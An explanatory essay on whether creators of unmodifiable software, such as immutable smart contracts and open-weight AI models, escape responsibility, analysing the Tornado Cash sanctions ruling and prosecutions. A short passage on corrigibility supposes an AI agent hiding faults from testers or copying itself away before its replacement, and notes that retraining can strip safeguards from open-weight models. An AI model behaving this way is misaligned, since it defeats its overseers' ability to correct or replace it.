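# Does making an AI system unmodifiable shift responsibility away from its creators?

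## What it means to give up control of software, and what kinds of responsibility are at stake

Unmodifiable software is software that its creator cannot change after releasing it. With most programs, the developer keeps post-release control, which is the power to change, restrict or stop software after others have begun to use it. For example, a company that finds a fault in a phone's operating system can send the phone a correction, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace it. A developer loses this control by storing a program on a blockchain with no means of altering it, publishing an AI model for anyone to download, or selling a device that cannot receive updates.

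The software keeps running, and sometimes it does harm or helps people do harm. Courts, regulators and philosophers then have to decide whether a creator who gave up the power to intervene also gave up responsibility for the harm. "Unmodifiable" means only that the creator can't change the software. Other people may still be able to, and the creator's responsibility depends a good deal on whether they can.

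### The argument from lost control

The case for the creator runs in three steps:

1. People answer only for what they control.
2. The creator of unmodifiable software no longer controls it.
3. So the creator does not answer for what it does.

In May 2020, the developers of the cryptocurrency-mixing service Tornado Cash had just destroyed their keys to its main programs. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) paraphrases co-founder Roman Storm as saying that nobody could now pin much on the developers, because self-executing code is self-executing code.

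An old idea in ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle, is that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors within their control. The entry notes that everyday judgements often break this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must have been in a position to know the possible consequences, and must have acted freely. That entry also reports an argument that people become less responsible for machines as they lose the ability to direct them or intervene, which creates a "responsibility gap".

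However, a creator can have control over a program at two different times. At release, the creator decides what the program does, how thoroughly to test it, whether to publish it and whether to keep a way of changing it. Afterwards, the creator may or may not be able to intervene. Locking the program removes only the later control. The designers of an automated decision system decide in advance how it will make decisions, and their programming may affect others years later.

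So the argument has a gap. If "control" includes control at release, the creator of unmodifiable software had control, and the conclusion does not follow. If it means only control after release, the conclusion follows, but the opening claim becomes hard to believe, because a builder has no control over a house's beams after handing over the keys and is still responsible if they fall. Locking the software is also a choice, and philosophers who hold people responsible by "tracing" an outcome back to an earlier free choice would count it.

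The argument can still succeed in law, because a legal rule can depend on either sense of the word. A rule about a product's condition on the day of sale applies to the seller whatever later happens to the update mechanism. A rule about who owns or operates a thing today may release someone who has given it up. Much of the dispute over unmodifiable software is about which sense a given rule depends on.

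### Four ways of releasing software

A hosted service stays on its maker's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. When the maker changes the program, users automatically get the new version with their next request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The maker can also watch for misuse and enforce its terms of use.

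A device with an update channel, such as a car or thermostat, has its own copy of the program. It periodically checks the maker's server for a newer version, downloads it, checks a digital signature to confirm that the file came from the maker, and installs it. The maker can therefore change the program after the sale, but only while it keeps the server running, and the owner may refuse the update or keep the device offline. Without an update channel, the maker can correct the program only by getting the device back.

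The maker of a published AI model uploads its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Other people copy the file to their own machines, where they can run it or train it further. The maker can take the file down and put up a better one, but, as Casper and colleagues point out, it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They contrast GPT-4o with OpenAI's own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. People who hold copies can also do nearly anything to them. They can switch off the filters that a maker supplies alongside a model, and with enough further training they can undo any safeguard inside it. People have retrained thousands of text models to remove their safeguards.

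A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The developer sends the program to the network, which records it at a public address. Anyone can then send a transaction to that address to run the program automatically. The program might, for instance, take a payment and assign the payer a digital asset. On Ethereum, a leading blockchain for such programs, the code at an address is ordinarily permanent. This appeals to users because they need not trust the developer to leave the rules alone, but it also prevents repairs. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), a technical design for rules that a blockchain enforces by itself, includes a strictly locked version with no administrator and no upgrade mechanism. According to the paper, if someone finds a flaw in this version, the developers can only set up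 a separate new system, and whatever users have placed in the old one stays there unless they can withdraw it through the normal process.

### Proxy contracts, and how developers destroy the right to upgrade

Developers who want to keep the power to make repairs split the software into two contracts. The proxy has a fixed address, holds the users' data and balances, and contains almost no instructions of its own. The logic contract contains the instructions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) compares the proxy to a permanent front desk and the logic contract to the back office behind it. The Ethereum guide *Upgrading smart contracts* sets out the path of a user's call:

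1. The user sends the call to the proxy.
2. The proxy has no function that matches the call, so a catch-all routine, the fallback function, takes over.
3. The fallback function looks up the logic contract's address, which the proxy keeps in its storage, and runs the code at that address on the proxy's own data. The instruction for this is `delegatecall`.
4. The result returns to the user through the proxy.

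To upgrade, the developer puts a new logic contract on the blockchain and overwrites the address in the proxy. The next call runs the new code on the existing balances. Only the stored address has changed, so both contracts are still immutable in the strict sense, as explained in *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* by OpenZeppelin, which publishes contract code for other developers to reuse.

Control therefore depends on who may move the pointer. In one common OpenZeppelin design, a small administrative contract holds this right. According to OpenZeppelin's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the contract's owner is the account that deployed the software or, in newer versions, an account the deployer names. The owner can transfer the right, for example to a group whose members must sign jointly or to a vote of token holders.

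The owner can also give up ownership permanently by calling `renounceOwnership`, which leaves the contract without an owner, so nobody can call the functions reserved for one again. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* describes this as a common step after a project's early, centrally run stage. In *Destroying or Sealing ProxyAdmin*, a thread on OpenZeppelin's forum, STC was looking for a provable way to end upgrades and settled on renouncing ownership of the administrative contract. The Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard (UUPS) puts the upgrade function inside the logic contract, so a developer can end upgrades by installing a final version that lacks the function. The tutorial *UUPS Proxies* explains that OpenZeppelin's standard code guards against this, so the developer must first install an intermediate version with a custom upgrade function.

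In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a ruling for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, Willett (2024) defined a mutable smart contract as one that some party manages and may change, and an immutable smart contract as one that nobody can alter or remove. A mutable contract can become immutable, but nobody can then reclaim control of it. The main Tornado Cash contracts became immutable in this way, and L2BEAT's *tornado cash* lists them as having "no admin, pause, or upgrade path".

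Creators can also lose control of software by accident. OpenZeppelin warns developers about transferring ownership to a wrong account that cannot use it, and about arrangements in which a contract locks indefinitely because the few people able to approve changes become unavailable. The software is then as fixed as if someone had intended it, but it is less clear that the creator's responsibility is the same.

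Far more developers keep the right to upgrade than use it. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts in the transaction histories of Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, of which only 83,085, about a tenth, had ever been upgraded. Many of these are wallets that share the same logic contract, so the number of separate projects is much smaller. Even so, a rule that based liability only on the ability to update would cover a lot of software that nobody has updated since release.

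Keeping the right to upgrade software is also dangerous. Wang and colleagues collected 37 upgrade-related security incidents, with losses of more than $400 million. Malicious code introduced through an upgrade caused 14 of them. A developer who destroys an upgrade key may therefore be protecting users from thieves, or from the developer's own later temptation to misuse it. Destroying the key is, on its own, weak evidence that the developer wants to escape liability.

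### Who can change software and who can stop it

The power to stop software is separate from the power to change it. For instance, OpenZeppelin supplies a tool that lets an administrator temporarily close a contract's restricted functions in an emergency without changing its code or settings.

| Form of release | Can the maker change it? | Can anyone else change it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
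| Hosted service | Yes | No | The maker |
| Device with an update channel | Yes, while the device connects and accepts updates | Sometimes the owner | The owner; also the maker, if it built in a remote stop |
| Open-weight model | No, except in its own copy | Yes, anyone with a copy | Each holder, for that copy only |
| Upgradeable smart contract | Yes, while the maker holds the upgrade right | Only someone who receives that right | Whoever holds the upgrade right or a pause function |
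| Immutable smart contract | No | No | Nobody, while the blockchain runs |

The makers of open-weight models and immutable contracts cannot modify what they have released, but the two cases differ greatly in whether someone else could be held responsible for harm. Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can repair it, corrupt it or switch it off, so when a copy causes harm, someone other than the maker often had full control of it. People may misuse an immutable contract, but nobody can repair it, alter it or switch it off.

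When many people contribute to a result, it is harder to decide who is to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A classic case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s because of software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, but difficulty in finding out who was responsible does not show that nobody was. The problem is especially serious for open-weight models, because people often modify and redistribute them several times, sometimes in different countries, before they do any damage.

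### Patchable and corrigible

Software is patchable if its maker built it so that they can correct faults after release. In AI safety, a system is called "corrigible" if it is disposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Any software can be patchable or unpatchable, since patchability is a matter of access. Corrigibility concerns how a system behaves when someone tries to use that access, so the term doesn't apply to a thermostat.

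An AI system can be patchable without being corrigible, and vice versa. A developer can patch an agent on its own servers by replacing the weights, but the agent would not be corrigible if it concealed its faults from testers or copied itself elsewhere before the replacement. A published model might stop whenever its user told it to and never obstruct retraining, yet its developer could not patch a copy on a stranger's computer. The stranger could patch that copy, but might want something quite different from what the developer would have wanted.

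### Five kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility", like "control", is ambiguous. A creator can be responsible for software in at least five senses, and the argument that creators aren't responsible for what they no longer control may hold for some of these senses but not others.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. It can apply to people who have broken no law. It depends on what the person caused, could have known and freely chose.

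Criminal liability allows the state to fine or imprison a person for conduct the law forbids. Prosecutors must usually prove a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, as well as an act. A developer's knowledge, and anything they kept doing after release, can therefore matter as much as the code.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person sues for compensation and has to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, perhaps by testing more before release or warning users afterwards.

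Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, though the injured person normally still has to prove the defect. The date a court uses to judge the product then matters, because people may discover a fault, or become able to correct it, only years after the sale.

Sanctions, which have little to do with compensation, freeze or "block" the property of listed people and organisations and forbid others to deal with them. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, describes their purpose as keeping targets such as terrorists out of the US financial system and changing their behaviour. Americans who deal with a listed party can face civil penalties even if they neither knew nor had reason to know that they were doing so. But a government can block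 only property. The main US statute, as Willett quotes it, covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest", and a program beyond everyone's control may not be anyone's property.

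## The Tornado Cash sanctions: when code nobody can change is not property

In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a group of programs, some of which the developers could no longer switch off. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The judges held that the immutable contracts, the programs nobody could change, were not property, so OFAC had no power to block them. Giving up control of the software therefore limited what the government could do about it, but the judges did not consider whether the developers were responsible for it.

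### How the mixer works

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who can match an address to a person can see the payments made from it. A mixer hides the trail by pooling many people's money. Tornado Cash has separate pool contracts for different currencies and amounts. Willett, who wrote the opinion, gives the example of a user who wants to move 100 Ether, Ethereum's own currency:

1. The user sends 100 Ether from one address to the 100-Ether pool and receives a password.
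2. The user later gives the pool the password. The pool contract checks it and pays 100 Ether to a second address, which has no visible link to the first.

Both steps run automatically. The privacy depends on how many people use the pool. If the pool has only one user, an observer can see that the 100 Ether going out are the 100 that came in. With five users, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, and with thousands it becomes very hard to trace.

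Withdrawing money costs a network fee, but a new address has no Ether to pay it. If the user sends it some from an old address, the link between the two becomes visible again. The developers therefore added relayers, third parties who pay the fee and recover it from the withdrawal along with their own charge. In the court's simplified example, the network fee is 1 Ether and the relayer charges 2, so 97 of the 100 Ether reach the second address. Relayers are optional and never have custody of the user's money.

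To become a relayer, a person deposits TORN, the project's own token, and joins a registry, which is a separate smart contract. On most relayed withdrawals, the registry collects a fee from the relayer and pays it to people who have locked their TORN in another contract, as they must to vote on the project's affairs. These fees later became part of Treasury's case.

At first the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently immutable. The developers then announced a token, TORN, and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on new projects and some optional features. The DAO cannot change the pools. By 2022 Tornado Cash therefore combined immutable pools with surrounding contracts that someone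 could still change, such as the relayer registry.

### The designation and the lawsuit

Treasury was worried about the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation that had stolen nearly a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency and laundered some of it through Tornado Cash. North Korea spends such money on nuclear weapons and missiles. But the mixer also had lawful users. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Another plaintiff, Kevin Vitale, began using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

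On 8 August 2022 OFAC added the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. Three months later it replaced this designation with one that listed 53 Ethereum addresses. The new designation described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO and blocked all of that entity's property within US jurisdiction. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software. It let people keep working with the published code, but not with the functions that pooled and moved money, and users could apply for a licence to recover funds trapped in the pools.

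The sanctions statutes required Treasury to establish three things. The district court in Texas accepted all three, but the Fifth Circuit needed to decide only one.

| What Treasury had to establish | District court | Fifth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash is a "person" or "entity" that the law can reach | Yes | Not decided |
| The smart contracts are "property" | Yes | No, as to the immutable ones |
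| Tornado Cash has an "interest" in them | Yes, because the DAO profits from the mixing and relaying | Not decided |

A Supreme Court decision earlier in 2024 helped the users. It ended the practice of deferring to a government agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Fifth Circuit judges decided what "property" meant without giving OFAC's view special weight.

### Why the judges held that the pools were not property

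The main sanctions statute dates from 1977 and does not define "property". Willett concluded from dictionaries of the period that property has to be "capable of being owned". An owner normally has the right to possess a thing, control it and, above all, exclude other people from it. Nobody could exclude anyone with an internet connection from the pools. Even under the sanctions, North Korean hackers could take their money out. The judges contrasted this with mutable contracts, which the developers could disconnect if they chose to comply.

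Treasury also relied on OFAC's regulations, which list many kinds of property, including "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a person can own everything else on the list, from bank deposits to patents, so the contracts and services it covers must also be ownable. He then gave separate reasons why the pools were neither contracts nor services.

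A contract needs at least two parties, so a "smart contract" is not necessarily a contract. The operator of a changeable mixer can offer to mix deposits, and a customer accepts by sending money. An immutable pool has no operator, so the customer has nobody to make a contract with.

The district court had answered this point by comparing the pools to a vending machine. A customer who puts in a coin makes a contract with the machine's owner, even though the owner is absent, because the owner has made a standing offer to everyone who passes. Willett rejected the comparison because the owner of a vending machine can restock, move, unplug or destroy it, and can withdraw the offer by turning it off. The developers of Tornado Cash could do none of this with the pools. If they had ever made an offer, he wrote, they revoked it when they made the pools immutable.

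This last step is weak. Withdrawing an offer normally stops the other side from accepting it, but the pools kept mixing money on exactly the same terms after 2020. If the owner of a vending machine welded it shut, connected it to a power supply that nobody could cut and walked away, it would be odd to say that the owner had withdrawn the offer, because the owner would have made it impossible to withdraw. The court's other reason, that someone has to owe the customer something, is better, because it is hard to name anyone who owed the pools' users anything once the code was running by itself.

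Willett classed the pools as tools that people use in performing a service, rather than as services themselves. He relied on a dictionary that defines a service as a form of human effort, such as labour or advice. The pools involve no such effort and do nothing until a user sends them a deposit or a password. He added that Tornado Cash would not own the pools even if it had rights in the services they provide, just as a client may own the right to a lawyer's services without owning the lawyer.

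### The argument from relayer fees

Treasury's best evidence that somebody still had a stake in the pools was financial. Its lawyers argued that Tornado Cash profited from the mixing service and therefore had an interest in the contracts that provided it, much as people have interests in patents and copyrights.

The judges gave several answers. The fees came from the mutable relayer registry, not from the pools, which entitled their creators to nothing. Treasury had no evidence that any foreign national had locked up TORN and so qualified for a share. Nothing in the record showed that Tornado Cash itself, the entity on the sanctions list, received any fees. Patents and copyrights were a poor comparison because people can own them. Finally, as the users pointed out, Treasury could not rely on this justification in court because it had not given it in the memorandum supporting its original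 decision.

Some of these answers concern the evidence in this case, and a better-prepared government might overcome them, for example by showing that particular foreigners had locked up their tokens and collected fees. The point about where the fees came from is also weaker than it looks, because the registry, though a separate program, earns money only because people withdraw from the pools. Someone who owns the only toll road to a public beach has a financial interest in the beach staying open without owning any of it. The judges avoided the question of whether that kind of interest would satisfy the statute by deciding that the pools were not property at all.

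### Unownable, or only abandoned?

The opinion's central inference is that nobody can own the pools because nobody can exclude others from them. The authorities that Willett quotes concern the *right* to exclude, but he shows only that nobody has the technical *ability* to do it. People often have one without the other. For example, a farmer whose land is too large to fence still owns it and can sue trespassers.

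The law can also keep people away from a program that no engineer can shut down. The sanctions didn't close Tornado Cash's pools, but they seem to have kept many people out. Transactions fell by 60% under the sanctions, according to *National Security Advisory*, a 2026 paper from the office of Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee.

One could also say that the developers abandoned the pools in 2020. That would not obviously help the users' case, because abandoned things are usually still property. A sofa left on the pavement has no owner, but anyone who takes it home can own it. If the pools were like the sofa, they would count as property under the court's own test.

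The Tornado Cash pools differ importantly from ordinary abandoned property because no finder can take possession of a pool, alter it or turn other users away for as long as the blockchain runs. But the loss of control can't fully explain why the pools might be unownable. A company that loses contact with a satellite can no longer steer it, repair it or keep anyone away from it, but still owns it. The developers of Tornado Cash had both lost the ability to control the pools and deliberately given up any claim to control them. Together, these facts make a stronger case that the pools were unownable than the loss of control does alone.

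This matters for developers who lose control by accident. Someone who loses the only key to a contract has not renounced control and may want it back. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning seems to cover that contract too, since nobody can change it, remove it or exclude people from it. But if renunciation is part of what makes a program unownable, this contract should still be ownable.

Treasury might have lost even if the judges had called the pools abandoned property. The statute also requires a foreign person to have an interest in the property, and people ordinarily keep no interest in what they have abandoned. But the case would then have centred on the fees, because token holders might profit from a program without being able to change it. That argument is much more promising for the government than trying to prove that someone owns a program nobody can control.

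### What the ruling left open

The judges expressly took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" or has an "interest" in the pools. As Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) pointed out, the decision therefore left the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place. The decision also gives little protection to projects that keep some control, as many DAOs do. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the court's reasoning does not seem to apply to those DAOs.

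The judges also did not rule on the developers' liability. The case concerned a power to block property, and the users who brought it distinguished the software from the "rogue persons and entities who abuse it". Dutch and American prosecutors had already charged the developers, and a decision about who owns a program does not settle whether its makers committed a crime. OFAC had also sanctioned one of them, Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Locking the pools could not protect him from that, because a person can be sanctioned regardless of what happens to their software.

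Willett acknowledged that the result had "real-world downsides", since some uncontrollable technology would now be outside OFAC's authority. He noted that the statute is older than the modern internet and said that closing its gaps is up to Congress.

### The delisting and the final judgment

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to the Texas court to enter judgment for the users. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that had filed a brief against the sanctions, reports in its commentary *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* that Treasury asked on 18 March 2025 for a judgment covering only the immutable contracts. Treasury argued that the appeal judges had not settled whether the mutable contracts were property. Alternatively, it asked for time to delist Tornado Cash.

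Three days later OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list, including its website and all the listed addresses. Treasury said it had exercised its "discretion" after reviewing the new legal and policy questions, and did not say that the ruling had obliged it to act. Government lawyers told the Texas court in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot, meaning the judge had nothing left to decide. Semenov stayed on the list. OFAC's official notice (2025) removed the cybercrime programme as a ground for his listing but kept the North Korea programme.

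The users still wanted a judgment, and Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* reported on 30 April 2025 that the Texas judge had permanently barred Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. In the passages that Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes, Judge Pitman reasoned that the case was not moot because Treasury had not promised to refrain from sanctioning Tornado Cash and might issue the same designation again. He declared the designation unlawful and set it aside. Treasury had wanted the ruling limited to immutable contracts, but he apparently did not limit it. The order is therefore broader than the Fifth Circuit's reasoning strictly supports, and it would be a mistake to read it as holding that mutable contracts are not property.

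In October 2023, a district judge in Florida had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, ruling against Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. The judge held that Tornado Cash was an "association" and that its smart contracts were property the government could block, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which might have disagreed with the Fifth and given the Supreme Court a reason to hear the issue.

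The delisting ended that possibility. Both sides asked the Eleventh Circuit to close the case, although Blockworks' *Appeals court grants motion to dismiss in Tornado Cash suit* quotes them disagreeing about when it had become moot. In early July 2025 the court granted the request, cancelled the contrary Florida ruling and sent the case back for dismissal. It never said whether it agreed with *Van Loon*. Treasury did not take *Van Loon* to the Supreme Court, so the decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

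### Attempts to change the statute

Several members of Congress have tried to close the gap through the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate digital assets. Congress.wiki lists two amendments that Democrats submitted to the House version. Sean Casten's would have created an explicit power to sanction decentralised smart contracts, and Gregory Meeks's would have confirmed that the President can designate certain "technological entities" whatever their ownership structure. In the Senate, Jack Reed filed an amendment in May 2026 that directly addressed the *Van Loon* ruling. It would have let the government sanction a smart contract whether or not anyone owned it or could modify it, according to Bankless' *Democrats File Anti-DeFi Amendments to CLARITY Act*.

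The Senate Banking Committee rejected attempts to restore the sanctions power and passed its part of the bill by 15 votes to 9, according to Solimano and L33tz in *'Pro Law Enforcement Bill' Clarity Passed Out of Committee*. Warren told the committee that criminals and foreign groups had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash. Solimano and L33tz replied that this figure was the total that had passed through it in the period covered by the criminal charges, and that about $1.5 billion of it was estimated to be illicit.

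Peter Van Valkenburgh, who runs Coin Center, objected that sanctions on immutable software can't work. He argued that the pools would keep running and the law would only stop Americans from using a good privacy tool. The 60% fall in transactions is evidence against his claim that sanctions can't work, though it doesn't show how many of the people who left were criminals. Driving away lawful users could still hinder the criminals who stay, because a mixer hides each user among the others and a smaller crowd hides them less well. But this would take privacy away from people like Almeida, so Van Valkenburgh's objection about the harm to lawful users remains.

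The bill gives Treasury a weaker tool, a "special measure" against transactions that it considers a serious money-laundering risk. Solimano and L33tz fear that it could have essentially the same effect as sanctions without any court asking whether code is property. The Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *National Security Issue Brief*, by contrast, objects that anyone in the United States could still use a targeted mixer from their own wallet, and that people abroad would run no sanctions risk. If so, the measure would restrict the banks and exchanges around an immutable program but leave direct use of it lawful.

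Treasury already has a power of this kind over foreign mixing, but it has dropped a plan to use it broadly. Daodu (2026) reported in *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance* that Treasury's financial-crimes bureau withdrew a 2023 proposal in October 2026 to make banks and exchanges report transactions involving foreign mixing. The bureau kept the option of acting against particular foreign mixers.

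The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, but a Senate motion to begin considering it failed by 49 votes to 50 on 15 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Could Help Crypto Firms Meet U.S. Anti-Money-Laundering Rules* (2026) described the matter as still unresolved in November.

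## Prosecutions and lawsuits against developers of self-running software

The Fifth Circuit decided what the government could do about a program. Four cases in other courts concern the liability of developers who had given up at least some control over their software by the time of the conduct at issue.

| Case | What the developers released | What they could still change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
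| Alexey Pertsev (Netherlands) | Tornado Cash | The website and relayer system, but not the pools | Convicted in May 2024; appeal pending |
| Roman Storm (United States) | Tornado Cash | The same | Convicted on one count, no verdict on two |
| Ooki DAO (United States) | A platform for trading with borrowed money | The founders handed control to token holders | Founders and DAO both penalised |
| Uniswap (United States) | An exchange for digital tokens | The company's own website, but not the exchange contracts | Federal and state claims dismissed |

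In the Ooki case the regulator objected to the service itself, but in the other three, strangers used working software to hide stolen money or cheat people.

### Alexey Pertsev and the decision to make software unstoppable

Pertsev founded Tornado Cash with Storm and Roman Semenov. Dutch police arrested him on 10 August 2022, two days after the American sanctions. On 14 May 2024, three judges convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He also lost a Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Dutch courts' summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. The charge covered 535,809 Ether, worth about $1.2 billion, which thieves had stolen in 36 hacks and sent through the pools.

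His lawyers argued that he had made a neutral tool, that users alone were guilty of misusing it, and that he had no influence over contracts that ran by themselves. The Court of East Brabant (2024) rejected this in three steps:

1. Tornado Cash itself did the laundering. Dutch law separates hiding where criminal money came from, which is one form of the offence, from acquiring or transferring it, which is another. Only the second requires control of the money, so it did not matter that users kept control of their deposits throughout.
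2. The founders were responsible for what Tornado Cash did because they had conceived, built and operated it. Its unstoppable nature did not excuse them, since it was no accident but the result of "conscious choices by the designers".
3. Pertsev had the necessary intent. Dutch law accepts "conditional intent", which means knowingly accepting a significant chance that something will happen, in this case that the deposits came from crime.

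In the second step, the judges answered the argument that Pertsev had no control over the software by pointing to his earlier choice to give up that control. They said that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it.

The judges also counted the locking of the pools against him. During the ceremony of May 2020, the team set the pools' operator address to zero, so that no one could control them any longer. The judges listed this among the steps that improved Tornado Cash's ability to conceal money, along with the 100-Ether pool, which suits people moving large sums, and a website that did not check identities. They reasoned that a locked pool assures its users of anonymity "without risk of human interference". In sentencing him, they called the tool a backdoor "designed to be unchangeable and unstoppable".

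Locking gives a donor who fears reprisals the same assurance it gives a thief, and it protects everyone's deposits from anyone who steals the developers' keys. The judges accepted that the team's goal was privacy, but objected that the team always put privacy above other people's property and the detection of crime. Their own figures don't support their description of the tool as inherently intended for criminals. By their widest estimate, almost 30% of the Ether deposited came from hacks. They thought the true share of criminal money might be higher, but that still leaves room for many lawful users.

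The evidence that the developers knew criminals were using the software is much stronger. International bodies had warned since 2014 that criminals used mixers. Pertsev took part in chats about particular thefts, and police and private parties wrote asking for help with stolen Ether. The three founders discussed the largest hack, of about $600 million, before the thieves began sending almost $450 million of the proceeds through the pools in April 2022.

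The judges pointed out that, even without control over the pools, Pertsev could have stopped promoting Tornado Cash, warned publicly about the misuse, or reported it to the authorities. Instead, the founders drafted a standard reply telling victims and investigators that they could not help.

Losing control of the software may even have weakened one of Pertsev's defences. Dutch law protects an intermediary that carries or stores other people's data from prosecution if it obeys an order to make criminal data inaccessible. That protection is of little use to a developer who has made it impossible to obey such an order. Pertsev's lawyers argued that prosecutors should have sent him one before prosecuting. The judges answered mainly that he was not that kind of intermediary, but they added that it was unclear what data he would have had to make inaccessible.

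It is hard to tell from the judgment whether the court would have convicted a founder who locked the pools in May 2020 and then left the project. The judges based responsibility for how the tool works on having designed it, and they thought it foreseeable from the start that criminals would use it. Under that reasoning, responsibility has no obvious time limit. But much of the proof of intent came from after May 2020, and the judges stressed that Pertsev was still working on Tornado Cash when police arrested him. Investigators also established that the thieves in two of the hacks had withdrawn money through relayers, a part of the system that Pertsev continued to develop.

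At a conference described in the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, his appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, asked whether somebody who cannot change code should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. She also argued that nobody prosecutes a car manufacturer when a robber escapes in one of its cars. The comparison is not exact, because driving is lawful whoever does it, whereas the laundering statute forbids hiding the origin of stolen money. Her question about how long responsibility lasts is harder to answer. The charge covered only the period up to his arrest, so the judges did not have to decide whether he was also responsible for the deposits that thieves made while he was in prison.

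Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. The Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch has not announced a hearing date, but the conference's moderator hoped the hearing would take place in 2027.

### Roman Storm and the parts of Tornado Cash that could still change

American prosecutors charged Storm over the same software, but with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A conspiracy requires an agreement with somebody else. The law firm Mayer Brown noted after the four-week trial in New York that both sides agreed that Storm had laundered nothing himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

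The defence relied heavily on the pools being locked. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), Storm's lawyers argued that the developers could not control how anyone used the contracts after releasing them, that users kept control of their own money, and that Storm had made no agreement with any criminal.

Prosecutors responded that Tornado Cash was a service that Storm and his co-founders kept operating and promoting while they knew thieves were using it. They said it had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned the founders over $12 million.

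The pools were only one part of that service, and the Dutch judgment describes the rest. Most people reached the pools through a website that the team had written. Since May 2020, copies of the website had been on a distributed file system that makes removal almost impossible, but the team could still publish new versions. In April 2022 the team announced a check that blocked addresses on a sanctions list. Two months earlier, Tornado Cash had activated the relayer registry, the system behind the fees that the Treasury later cited in *Van Loon*. At a hearing in April 2026, prosecutors pointed to payments for an Ethereum cloud service that Tornado Cash used, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. They raised the payments mainly to show that New York was the right place for the trial, but monthly payments to a supplier also show that someone was still running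 part of the service.

Storm's lawyers partly conceded this when they said that he had put safeguards in place, including efforts to block users by location. That is consistent with the claim that he had no control only if the claim is about the pools, since he could block people from the website but not from the pools.

Storm's remaining control probably gave him little power to prevent laundering. The Dutch judges found the sanctions check easy to evade, since a thief could pass the money through an intermediate address first or use a copy of the website's public code without the check. Closing the website would probably not have stopped North Korea's hackers, who could have sent transactions to the pools directly. The locked pools are therefore a good defense against most of the complaint that he failed to prevent laundering, but not much of one against the complaint that he went on helping,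 because people can help with a crime that would have happened anyway. According to the DeFi Education Fund, his lawyers have tried to confine prosecutors to the first complaint, arguing that someone who fails to stop a wrong has not thereby agreed to help with it.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports from the verdict form that the jurors deadlocked on the other two charges, money laundering and sanctions, so they did not acquit him of anything.

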